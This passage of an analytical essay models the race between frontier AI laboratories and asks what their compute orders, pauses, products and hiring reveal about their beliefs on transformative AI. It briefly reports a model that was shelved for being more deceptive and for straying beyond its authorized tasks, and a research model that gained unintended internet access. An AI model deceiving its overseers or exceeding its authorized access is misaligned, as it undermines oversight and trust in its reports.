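| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

Halving the importance of a head start, which brings the model closer to a market with several lasting firms, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. But Gan chose the original value so that the laboratories would spend 50% on research, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario. The model therefore shows how large the reward for speed must be to explain such a race, but not whether real companies face that reward. If racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, a shared rule reduces the risk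 to about 4%, and a racing laboratory accepts a month's delay to cut the risk by 1.7%.

Safety rules that don't limit speed have a limited effect in the model. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 54%, but research would rise to 75% of compute, the most that the rule allows. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for audits but doesn't limit speed.

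A laboratory can also slow down alone. Gan describes how rivals would respond and the resulting risk, and the effect on the laboratory itself follows from the model's equations.

| Its compute for research | Rivals' research | Its chance of the prize | Probability of catastrophe | Its expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 75% | 100 |
| 10% | 46% | 19% | 68% | 99 |
| 5% | 44% | 14% | 65% | 97 |
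| 0.06% | 35% | 1% | 57% | 79 |

Even the most extreme restraint achieves only 27% of what a common rule would. But cutting research from 50% to 10% lowers the laboratory's expected value by only about 1%, because the laboratory is more likely to survive to benefit from what it wins. A company that cares only about profit would still refuse the cut, but one that gives even a little weight to other people's survival should accept it.

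This result depends on danger adding up across laboratories. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced firm creates danger, so if two firms are tied and one stops, the risk stays the same until the other stops too.

### Must a responsible believer race?

Some people who expect transformative AI soon think a responsible company has to race because others will. They reason that someone will build it soon whatever any one company does, and that the outcome depends on how careful the leading developer is. The company thinks it is more careful than its rivals and has to be near the front to have any influence. It also has to assume that taking part won't speed up its rivals enough to cancel the benefit.

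Amodei makes a more modest argument, that Anthropic should set an example that rivals copy in order to attract staff and customers. He writes that this "Race to the Top" doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can also set an example from behind, though less effectively. He thinks stopping would be infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

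Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), argued that if things go well 80% of the time when Anthropic builds AI quickly but only 60% when a rival does, it is a bad bet for Anthropic to stop alone.

Whether racing helps depends on Anthropic's chance of winning. If it is one in three, racing raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. The benefit disappears if Anthropic's presence makes everyone hurry enough to lower the chance of a good outcome by seven percentage points. In Gan's model, where all laboratories are equally careful, the risk of catastrophe falls by 18 points if one laboratory almost stops. To outweigh that reduction, a company with a one in three chance of winning would have to be roughly 54 points safer than its rivals.

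The company may also be wrong about how careful it is. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that even developers trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. If Anthropic has a 60% chance of being 20 points safer than its rivals and a 40% chance of being 20 points less safe, it is four points safer on average, and racing improves the outcome by little more than one point.

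*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, rejects the claim that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. They argue that racing increases several risks, that its benefits may be smaller than people think, and that it makes rivals more likely to race. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly objects that Anthropic leads others to race to superintelligence by doing so itself, when it could set an example from second place. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to tell whether the others have stopped.

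The best reply is that withdrawing wouldn't make the others stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes, at second hand, Anthropic's statement that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. This is a good reason not to drop out if rivals are close and less careful, but a much weaker reason to go at full speed, since a company can slow down a good deal and still be near the front.

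Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes a different order of events for the AI Futures Project. AI research would pause as soon as possible while governments tried to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if China was determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, so a domestic slowdown would not be enough.

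Leaders of the companies say they would slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh quote remarks from January 2026 in which Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, favoured a joint pause. According to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026), in September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down, while Nvidia's chief executive opposed it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing progress. They describe each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

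These statements don't establish that the companies would keep an agreement. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would support a joint pause because they prefer stopping together to racing together, but each would then break it.

Expecting transformative AI soon also doesn't commit anyone to racing. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicts very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and calls for a pause. A nearer date makes action more urgent, but whether to speed up or slow down depends on the danger and on how rivals would respond.

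### Delays, pauses and shelved models in 2026

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

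The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses less than half a day of progress per week.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates the median effects of these waits if they apply throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development.

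| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

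In Gan's model, a delay of two or three days at every laboratory would lower a 75% risk of catastrophe by about 0.2 percentage points, and a delay of four weeks would lower it by about two points. These figures assume that safety research continues at its usual rate. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a serious weakness in its security, the delay could lower the risk by much more than an ordinary delay of the same length.

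Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower might expose a fake pause. Investors were not alarmed, and Parekh cites a Reuters report that the shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that a group had found Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before.

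OpenAI has stopped work more abruptly. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The September pause was much shorter than Anthropic's delay but covered more of the work, so OpenAI may have lost more progress. The pause was also a response to an incident, and a company that doesn't expect transformative AI might also stop work after losing control of its software.

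OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays a report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that Amodei has said Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. Holding back a release loses the company sales and protects the public from misuse, but it needn't slow the race, because the company can still use the model for research and has more compute free for it. The same applies to the 20 days in June when, by Parekh's account, the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market.

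Anthropic's delay fits poorly with its prospectus from the month before. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but the rest of its plan for slowing down had to apply to the whole industry. If the six-week delay is as substantial as Amodei believes, Anthropic has now done alone part of what it said the industry had to do together. But the delay hardly departs from the prospectus if it sets Anthropic back by only two or three days.

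The 14-day wait is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic told investors. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic said it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, and the wait slows that work. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment for now, so it can drop it if rivals start to pull ahead.

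## How to test whether an action reveals a belief

Anthropic's 14-day wait could mean the company expects AI to speed up its own development soon. It could also be an inexpensive way to please regulators. To choose between such explanations, an outsider has to compare how likely a company would be to take the same action if it held the belief and if it didn't.

### A procedure in five steps

1. Describe a believer and a sceptic with the same aims, money, customers and rivals.
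2. Work out what each would do.
3. Estimate the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the action from the believer divided by its probability from the sceptic.
4. Ask what it would cost the sceptic to imitate the believer, and move the ratio towards one if imitation would pay.
5. Multiply the odds that the company is a believer by the ratio.

The aims have to match because a sceptic that wants to be first may buy more compute than a believer that prioritizes survival. The difference in their spending would mostly reflect their different aims.

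Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be a believer or a sceptic. If a believer would take some action with probability 0.9 and a sceptic with probability 0.8, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.125, and seeing the action raises the probability that the company is a believer from 50% to only 53%. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.03, the ratio is 10 and the probability rises to 91%. Most believers would not take the second action, but it is strong evidence because sceptics would take it much less often. An action is diagnostic if its ratio is far from 1 in either direction.

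These probabilities are judgements, since nobody has a sample of companies whose beliefs are known. Errors in the small ones change the result most. If the sceptic's 0.03 should be 0.1, the ratio falls to 3 and the probability to 75%. The starting probability matters too, because an outsider who began at 10% would reach only 53% with a ratio of 10.

The description of the action also has to be specific. The table shows illustrative probabilities that a believer and a sceptic would choose each of the three compute orders (in billions of dollars a year) from the earlier worked example.

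| Order | Believer | Sceptic | Ratio | Probability of a believer, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 14% |
| 167 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 667 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 10 | 91% |
| Any of the three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Knowing only that the company ordered compute is useless here, but knowing how much it ordered can be very informative.

If taking an action makes it more likely that a company holds a belief, not taking it must make that less likely. For example, a company might take the action with probability 0.9 if it held the belief and 0.8 if it didn't. If it doesn't act, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.2, which lowers the probability that it holds the belief from 50% to 33%. *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy* argues that some critics break this rule by treating both hiring and cost-cutting at a laboratory as signs that AI doesn't work.

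### What a sceptic would pay to look like a believer

A sceptic may act like a believer to attract investors or staff. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed when a costly action can still distinguish two kinds of people. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others 2, and employers can't tell them apart. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2, and doesn't change what either group produces.

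Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit of education costs less productive workers 1 and more productive workers half that. The less productive workers won't get the education if it costs them more than the extra 1 in pay, so the requirement has to be above 1 unit. The more productive workers will get it as long as the requirement is below 2 units. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the two groups perfectly.

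Both groups can also end up making the same choice, which economists call pooling. If half the workers are in each group, employers might pay 1.5 to those with the required education and 1 to those without. As long as the requirement is below 0.5, everyone studies to get the higher pay, and employers learn nothing about who is more productive.

Compute orders can work in the same way. Suppose investors will add $30 billion to the value of any company they think is a believer. A sceptic expects to lose 80 cents on each extra dollar of firm orders, and a believer expects to lose 30 cents. The sceptic will copy any order below $37.5 billion, and the believer is willing to go up to $100 billion, so an order reveals belief only if it falls between those amounts. If the company could leave after paying 15% of the total, about the share Anthropic was bound to pay under its October contract with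 SpaceX, the sceptic would lose at most 15 cents per dollar and could afford to copy orders of up to $200 billion. An outsider should therefore look at what the company can't avoid paying rather than at the order's total.

Spence adds that if education is productive enough relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and it may stop being a signal. Similarly, rapid growth in sales of ordinary AI makes large compute orders weaker evidence of belief in transformative AI, because a sceptic could make money from the same data centre.

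Some evidence is hard to fake because it is in the past. Spence uses the term "indices" for characteristics that a person can't change, such as police and service records. What a founder wrote about AI before having any shares to sell is an index, but it is evidence only of what the founder believed then.

### What statements can reveal

A company spends almost nothing to make a forecast in an interview, so economists would call the forecast cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled a well-informed sender who reports to someone whose decision affects them both. In their model, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. The most informative outcome is more useful to the listener when the two have similar interests.

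In a standard numerical version, the company's probability of transformative AI within three years is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Investors want to act on the true figure, but the company wants them to act as if it were 10 points higher, and each side's loss grows with the square of the error. From what the company says, investors can learn at most whether the figure is above or below 30%. They assume 65% if the company says "high" and 15% if it says "low". A company at exactly 30% would like them to assume 40%, which is halfway between 15% and 65%, so it has no preference between the two answers. Companies above 30% prefer "high" and those below prefer "low".

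If the company wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, investors could learn nothing from what it said. Even at 10 points, they could learn nothing from a chief executive's choice between 80% and 90%.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), full honesty is possible when both sides want the same thing, and talk is worthless when their interests are directly opposed. AI companies are usually between these extremes, partly because they have several audiences. Predicting that transformative AI will arrive soon may attract investors, but it may also bring stricter regulation.

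Statements in a prospectus are different because lying in one can lead to lawsuits. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places such cases on a continuum between cheap talk and disclosures that the listener can verify. But the threat of a lawsuit mainly discourages companies from leaving out risks. Lawyers for a company that doubts AI will progress rapidly might well add a warning about it anyway, so the warning is weaker evidence of belief than a forecast that the company could be sued for exaggerating.

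### Evidence counted twice

An outsider who finds ten independent actions, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, can multiply the ratios. The result is about 3.2, which raises a 50% probability to 76%.

The actions are rarely independent. Suppose a believer needs outside capital with probability 0.9 and a sceptic with probability 0.8, and a company takes all ten actions if it needs capital and none otherwise. The first action has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Once a company has taken it, the other nine are certain for believers and sceptics alike, so each has a ratio of 1. All ten together therefore have a ratio of 1.125, which raises the probability that the company is a believer from 50% to 53%.

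The correct method is to estimate how likely each new action was, given the evidence already counted. If the actions are connected to the belief only through the need for capital, no number of them can raise the probability that the organization holds the belief above 53%.

Counting actions with a common cause as separate evidence can make a company look sceptical that transformative AI is near. *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy* opens with a list of things critics cite against OpenAI, including advertisements, adult content, shopping fees and a share of customers' scientific discoveries. A company that needed revenue might try all four, so they should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

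### Why choices can't separate beliefs from values

A large bet may come from a high probability or a large prize, and in the contest model both lead to the same spending.

The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to infer a person's probabilities from choices between bets. Someone who would rather receive $100 if it rains than a 30% chance of $100 must think rain is more than 30% likely. But this inference assumes that $100 is worth the same to them in wet and dry weather. Economists use the term "state-dependent utility" for cases where the value of money depends on what happens.

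Transformative AI could greatly change how useful money is. Suppose an organization would rather receive $1 billion if transformative AI does not arrive within three years than $1 billion if it does. Savage's method implies that the organization thinks arrival is less than 50% likely. But an organization that is 80% sure of arrival would make the same choice if it expected money to be only a tenth as useful afterwards, because 0.8 × 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. All its choices between such bets would match those of an organization that gives arrival a 29% chance and expects money to be equally useful either way. Both would value a promise of $1 if transformative AI arrives at 0.4 times a promise of $1 if it does not.

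Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, show that within Savage's framework the same choices then fit more than one set of probabilities. The economist Drèze explains that this happens because probabilities and values enter the calculation only as products.

Market prices have this problem too. The latest version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) reports that bond yields fell mainly around the AI model releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. The data can't show whether yields fell because investors expected slower growth, a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, gains from AI that would go to people who own risky assets, or gains that would make government debt safer.

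Drèze describes two ways to separate beliefs from values, using the example of a sailor who plans to cross the Atlantic as a storm builds. The sailor's bets on what will happen can't reveal his probabilities. His choices reveal more when he can change those probabilities, either by taking on a crew, which lowers the risk of losing the mast, or by waiting for tomorrow's forecast.

The amount an organization would pay to improve its chance of winning reveals how much it values winning. If it would pay up to $1 billion to raise that chance by one percentage point, winning is worth about $100 billion to it. If it would also pay up to $30 billion to take part in the race, it must put its chance of winning at about 30%.

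A sudden jump in spending after new information suggests that the organization wasn't very confident beforehand. Suppose an organization spends in proportion to the probability of transformative AI multiplied by the prize, and then learns something that is ten times as likely if the technology is near as if it isn't. If it began with a probability of 30%, it moves to 81% and multiplies its spending by 2.7, but if it began at 95%, it moves to 99.5% and spends only 5% more. The size of the prize doesn't affect these ratios, because it is the same before and after the news.

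Drèze admits that the conditions for completely separating beliefs from values will rarely hold. An outsider would need to know how strong the news was and that it hadn't changed what the organization stood to gain. A breakthrough that also drew in new rivals would change both the organization's beliefs and its potential gain.

### Whose belief, and from when?

A company's founders, staff and board may disagree, although we have so far treated the company as having a single belief. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people in the same organization often look at the same data and reach very different conclusions about timelines.

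A company's strategy can change sharply when one board member changes their mind. Suppose three members of a five-person board put the chance of transformative AI within three years at 30% and two put it at 90%. Their average is 54%, but if they decide by majority vote, the company acts as if the chance were 30%. If one of the three moves to 90%, the average rises only to 66%, but the company now acts as if the chance were 90%.

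A divided company also tends to choose actions that both sides can accept. A chief executive who expects transformative AI and a finance chief who expects growing cloud sales may both approve the same data centre, so their agreement reveals little about what either believes. An outsider should ask who made each decision and why, since an employee who sells shares may just want to buy a house.

Decisions can also outlast the beliefs behind them. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that Microsoft's leases that had not yet started grew from $155.1 billion in December 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, and that some won't start until its 2031 financial year. The rent Microsoft pays in 2031 will be evidence of what it believed when it signed the leases. Only the $41.5 billion increase is evidence of what it believed in early 2026, since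 the rest dates from earlier decisions. A company's choice to stay in a contract it could leave cheaply is also evidence of its current beliefs.

This also affects the case against the laboratories. *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy*, written in early 2026, points out that many of the decisions critics cite date from the previous eighteen months, when superintelligence looked less certain.

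### Investment as a forecast

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026, treats investment by the largest technology companies as an implicit forecast. It reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing over $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. By comparison, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom in expert systems, an earlier kind of AI, received about $500 million over a decade. The review concludes that today's companies have "skin in the game". It also warns that these companies make the boldest forecasts, so their words and spending may reinforce each other. They may also be spending out of fear of their rivals, or because they have few other attractive investments.

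The right comparison for these four companies is a sceptic that also owns a large cloud business, has plenty of cash and faces the same rivals. Its customers already pay for AI, and it might lose them if it didn't build data centres, so it has reason to build without imitating anyone. The contrast with the 1980s doesn't help much, because a sceptic also expects AI to be far more valuable than expert systems were. If a company that expects transformative AI soon has about a 90% chance of investing on this scale, and a sceptic has about an 80% chance, the investment raises the probability that a company holds that belief from 50% to 53%.

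The amount invested could be more informative than the fact of investing. Wachter and Wachter add up actual and expected investment by five companies (these four and Oracle) from 2024 to 2027, totalling about $2.45 trillion. They calculate that AI productivity would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 for this investment to break even. If there are no further jumps in productivity, that increase adds about 5% to economic output by 2030, which is roughly what someone who thinks AI is valuable but doubts it will soon be transformative might expect. Their most dramatic scenario adds 58%, but it requires two more jumps of the same size. They assume a 50% chance of a jump in each of two years rather than inferring that chance from the investment.

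The investment could also reflect hopes for the future. By Wachter and Wachter's formula, a certain 2.7-fold increase would justify the same amount of capital as an even chance of a 4.9-fold increase or a one in ten chance of a 33-fold increase. The same spending is therefore consistent with a sceptic's forecast or a long shot on something much bigger. In slides from May, they acknowledge that their estimate may not separate the size of the increase from the probability of later ones.

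The review also risks counting some evidence twice. Its summary lists trends in compute and capital investment as separate signals, but companies use much of that investment to buy compute. Only the part of compute growth that comes from better or cheaper chips is clearly separate. Forecasts can also cause investment, as the review explains. Chipmakers used Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles regularly, as a plan because they feared falling behind it. If a company invests because a published forecast persuaded it, its spending is not additional evidence for that forecast.

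Finally, a company's belief is only partial evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose well-informed companies would believe it is near in 70% of cases where it is and in 40% of cases where it isn't. Proof that a company believed would then raise the probability of a near arrival from 50% to 64%. An action that believers would take with probability 0.3 and non-believers with probability 0.03 would raise it to 61%. Heavy investment, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, would raise it to only 51%.

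## What AI companies' actions show about their beliefs

The products AI companies sell are often weak evidence about whether the companies believe their own forecasts. Critics who doubt that they do usually point to products such as adverts, video apps and office software. Most of these can pay for themselves within months, so a company's beliefs about the next few years hardly affect whether to launch them.

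### How quickly a product pays for itself

Suppose a product earns $1 a year until transformative AI makes it worthless, and the company discounts later income at 10% a year. If the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year is h, the product is worth 1/(0.1 + h) dollars. Using the values of h from the charitable funder's example, a believer (h = 0.3) would pay up to $2.50 for it and a sceptic (h = 0.03) up to about $7.70.

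Both would therefore launch a product that costs less than two and a half years of its income. Only the sceptic would launch one that costs, say, five years of income. The gap widens if the product is slow to build, because the believer may never get to sell it. With a two-year wait before launch, the believer should pay at most $1.10 and the sceptic $5.90. (A believer might go a little higher for a product that would keep it alive if its forecast proved wrong.)

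### Sora and adverts

In September 2025, OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), the company hoped to win some of the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that short videos bring to TikTok and YouTube.

Newport contrasted the app with Altman's earlier claims. Altman had compared the release of GPT-5 to the first atomic bomb test, and written in 2021 that software would do more and more of people's work. Now he was courting advertisers with fake videos of historical figures and considering erotica for adult users. Newport concluded that OpenAI had spent tens of billions of dollars on a technology that it then found too weak to transform the world by itself.

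Altman replied to similar criticism on X. As quoted in Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora*, he wrote that OpenAI needed capital mostly to build AI that can do science, and that almost all its research effort went to AGI. He said the Sora app would make people smile and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need".

The reply explains why a company that expects transformative AI soon would want revenue, but not why it would seek it from a product that uses so many chips. Axios' *Sora shows tech is still moving fast and breaking things* (2025) points out that a month earlier Altman had warned that a shortage of compute might force OpenAI to choose between curing cancer and teaching children. Newport also noted that Sora was expensive to run, since subscribers paying $20 a month were limited to 50 low-resolution videos, whereas TikTok costs so little to run that it can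 pay its creators. A company that expected transformative AI soon and wanted to build it first should have been reluctant to use its chips this way.

But many sceptics would have been reluctant too, since an expensive app with no proven income is a poor business. If 12% of believers and 15% of sceptics would have launched Sora in OpenAI's position, the likelihood ratio is 0.8, which lowers a 50% probability that OpenAI was a believer to 44%.

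OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close its Sora video app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to concentrate its staff and computing on fewer things, and that Sora was using a lot of compute while every frontier developer was short of it. The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January downloads had fallen 45%. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but the deal ended before either company paid the other. Sora's researchers moved to simulating the physical world for robotics.

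If launching Sora was evidence that OpenAI didn't expect transformative AI soon, closing it to save chips should be weak evidence that it did, although Newport had written that it hardly mattered whether Sora lasted. The evidence is weak because a sceptical company would also close an expensive app that was losing users. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a report that OpenAI wanted the resources for more profitable investments, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) suggests that it was trying to impress investors with business products.

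The adverts in ChatGPT are even weaker evidence than Sora, because they use little compute. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would test them on free and low-cost accounts. Demis Hassabis told Heath (2026) that Google had no plans for adverts in its chatbot, Gemini, and guessed that OpenAI felt it needed more revenue. Yet Hassabis expected AGI later than his competitors. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026), he put it 5 to 10 years away that same month, while people at OpenAI and Anthropic had suggested 2026 or 2027.

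OpenAI introduced chatbot adverts before Google did. This suggests, though from a sample of only two companies, that adverts reflect a need for money more than a belief about when transformative AI will arrive. If they were a sign of long timelines, Google should have introduced them first. Google could wait because it already earns plenty from adverts elsewhere.

A December 2025 report is more worrying for those who think OpenAI is a believer. Altman had declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT as Google caught up. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* relays a Wall Street Journal account suggesting that OpenAI "may have to pause" its pursuit of AGI to survive. A believer that wanted to be first would stop that research only in desperation, so a long pause would be strong evidence that OpenAI is not a believer.

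There is little sign that OpenAI has given up on AGI in favour of advertising. By late March, it had finished the initial development of its next major family of models, according to a report cited by Axios. Its code red also delayed the adverts, which would be odd if advertising were now its priority.

Newport's argument works better against OpenAI's planned consumer device than against Sora. The company announced the device in early 2025 and can't ship it before February 2027, which matches the two-year wait in the example above. But a company that expects transformative AI soon could still justify building the device, because a product made for talking to AI may become more useful as the AI improves. The calculation above assumed that the product would become worthless.

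### Hiring people to sell

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) counts the jobs AI companies were advertising in early March 2026. Sales and related work, which the paper calls "go-to-market", had become the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
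| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI, a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI was advertising roughly 700 jobs, of which about 200 were in sales and 50 in research. The total is estimated from its 21 chip design openings, which made up 3% of the list. These figures might suggest, but do not establish, that the company no longer expects to build AI that could do the selling itself.

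However, a salesperson quickly earns back their cost. Suppose one costs $400,000 a year and brings in $1 million of gross profit. The company should hire that person unless it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that transformative AI will make the job pointless almost immediately. Amodei's even odds of arrival within one to three years imply a much lower chance than that.

The fastest growth was in jobs helping customers put AI to use. A company that expects transformative AI soon, but expects revenue to lag well behind it, has a particular reason to fill these jobs, because they shorten the lag. A sceptic would fill them too, because Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly. According to Parekh, its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Anthropic was also starting from a small base, and in its prospectus, quoted by Garfinkle, it warned investors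 of its "limited experience building, managing, and scaling a direct sales force".

The small share of job openings in research is no more informative. Denain and Hutcheson caution that openings don't show how many people already work in a team, and that one listing for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none. Research also depends heavily on compute, and a company that expects AI to do its research soon has less reason to recruit researchers. I think a company is about equally likely to hire salespeople whether or not it expects transformative AI soon. Hiring people for projects that won't earn anything until the 2030s would be better evidence that it doesn't.

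### Training models to do office work

Patel's objection is harder to answer because it concerns research as well as products. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) observes that developers pay an industry of suppliers to build training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises a skill and receives a score. The skill might be navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel.

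He argues that either models will soon learn on the job as people do, which would make this practice pointless, or they won't, in which case AGI isn't imminent. People don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might use. He thinks the developers wouldn't be paying to teach these skills one at a time if they expected human-like learning soon.

Some people who expect very fast progress told Patel that the training is a step towards an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make models learn properly. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He also points out that an AI researcher doesn't need to use PowerPoint as well as a consultant does.

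A second reply is that teaching a skill once, before release, is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one workplace. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel answers that the model would need separate training for each laboratory's slide preparation, and again for the next small task.

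The best reply is that developers need to sell this year's model while they work on a better one. If a set of finance exercises costs $30 million and adds $10 million a month in profit, it pays for itself in three months, so a developer that expects it to be obsolete in two years should still buy it. One of Patel's readers interpreted OpenAI's recruitment of Wall Street staff as preparation for selling specialized models to customers who pay well, but said that collecting data from a much wider range of jobs would be evidence against this.

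Another reader suggested that practising many different tasks might be how models learn to learn. One test is whether models trained in more environments pick up new tasks faster after release, without further training. If they do, this training is part of the route to AGI, and a company that expects AGI soon would buy as much of the training as it could use.

The job listings give this second view some support. Denain and Hutcheson found that Anthropic was recruiting for a team that builds very realistic settings in which agents work on long tasks, and that OpenAI was recruiting researchers to train models through simulators and self-play. These jobs seem aimed more at developing general ability than at teaching models to use particular software such as PowerPoint.

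Patel's doubts about automated research also look weaker than they did in December 2025. By August 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development, although nobody had yet built a model that learns as people do. Leading that share of the work is still far from inventing such a model. Patel expects AGI within a decade or two, and his argument works best against someone who is sure it will arrive within a year. A ratio of about 0.8 seems fair, because a sceptic would expect to use the exercises for longer and would have no better method to wait for.

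### Data centres, forecasts and pay

Spending on data centres is the most commonly cited evidence that AI companies expect transformative AI soon, but a company that doubted this would also have strong reasons to build, because of its rivals and existing customers. Anthropic's spending has become weaker evidence as its sales have grown. In the first quarter of 2025, it spent about $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh. By the second quarter of 2026, this had fallen to 48 cents.

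A company that spends $2.51 to earn a dollar must expect something to change, but that could be just the rapid growth in ordinary AI sales that followed. Many companies with no view about transformative AI would want more capacity if they spent 48 cents to earn a dollar. I would give Anthropic's spending in early 2025 a ratio of about 1.5 and its recent orders about 1.2.

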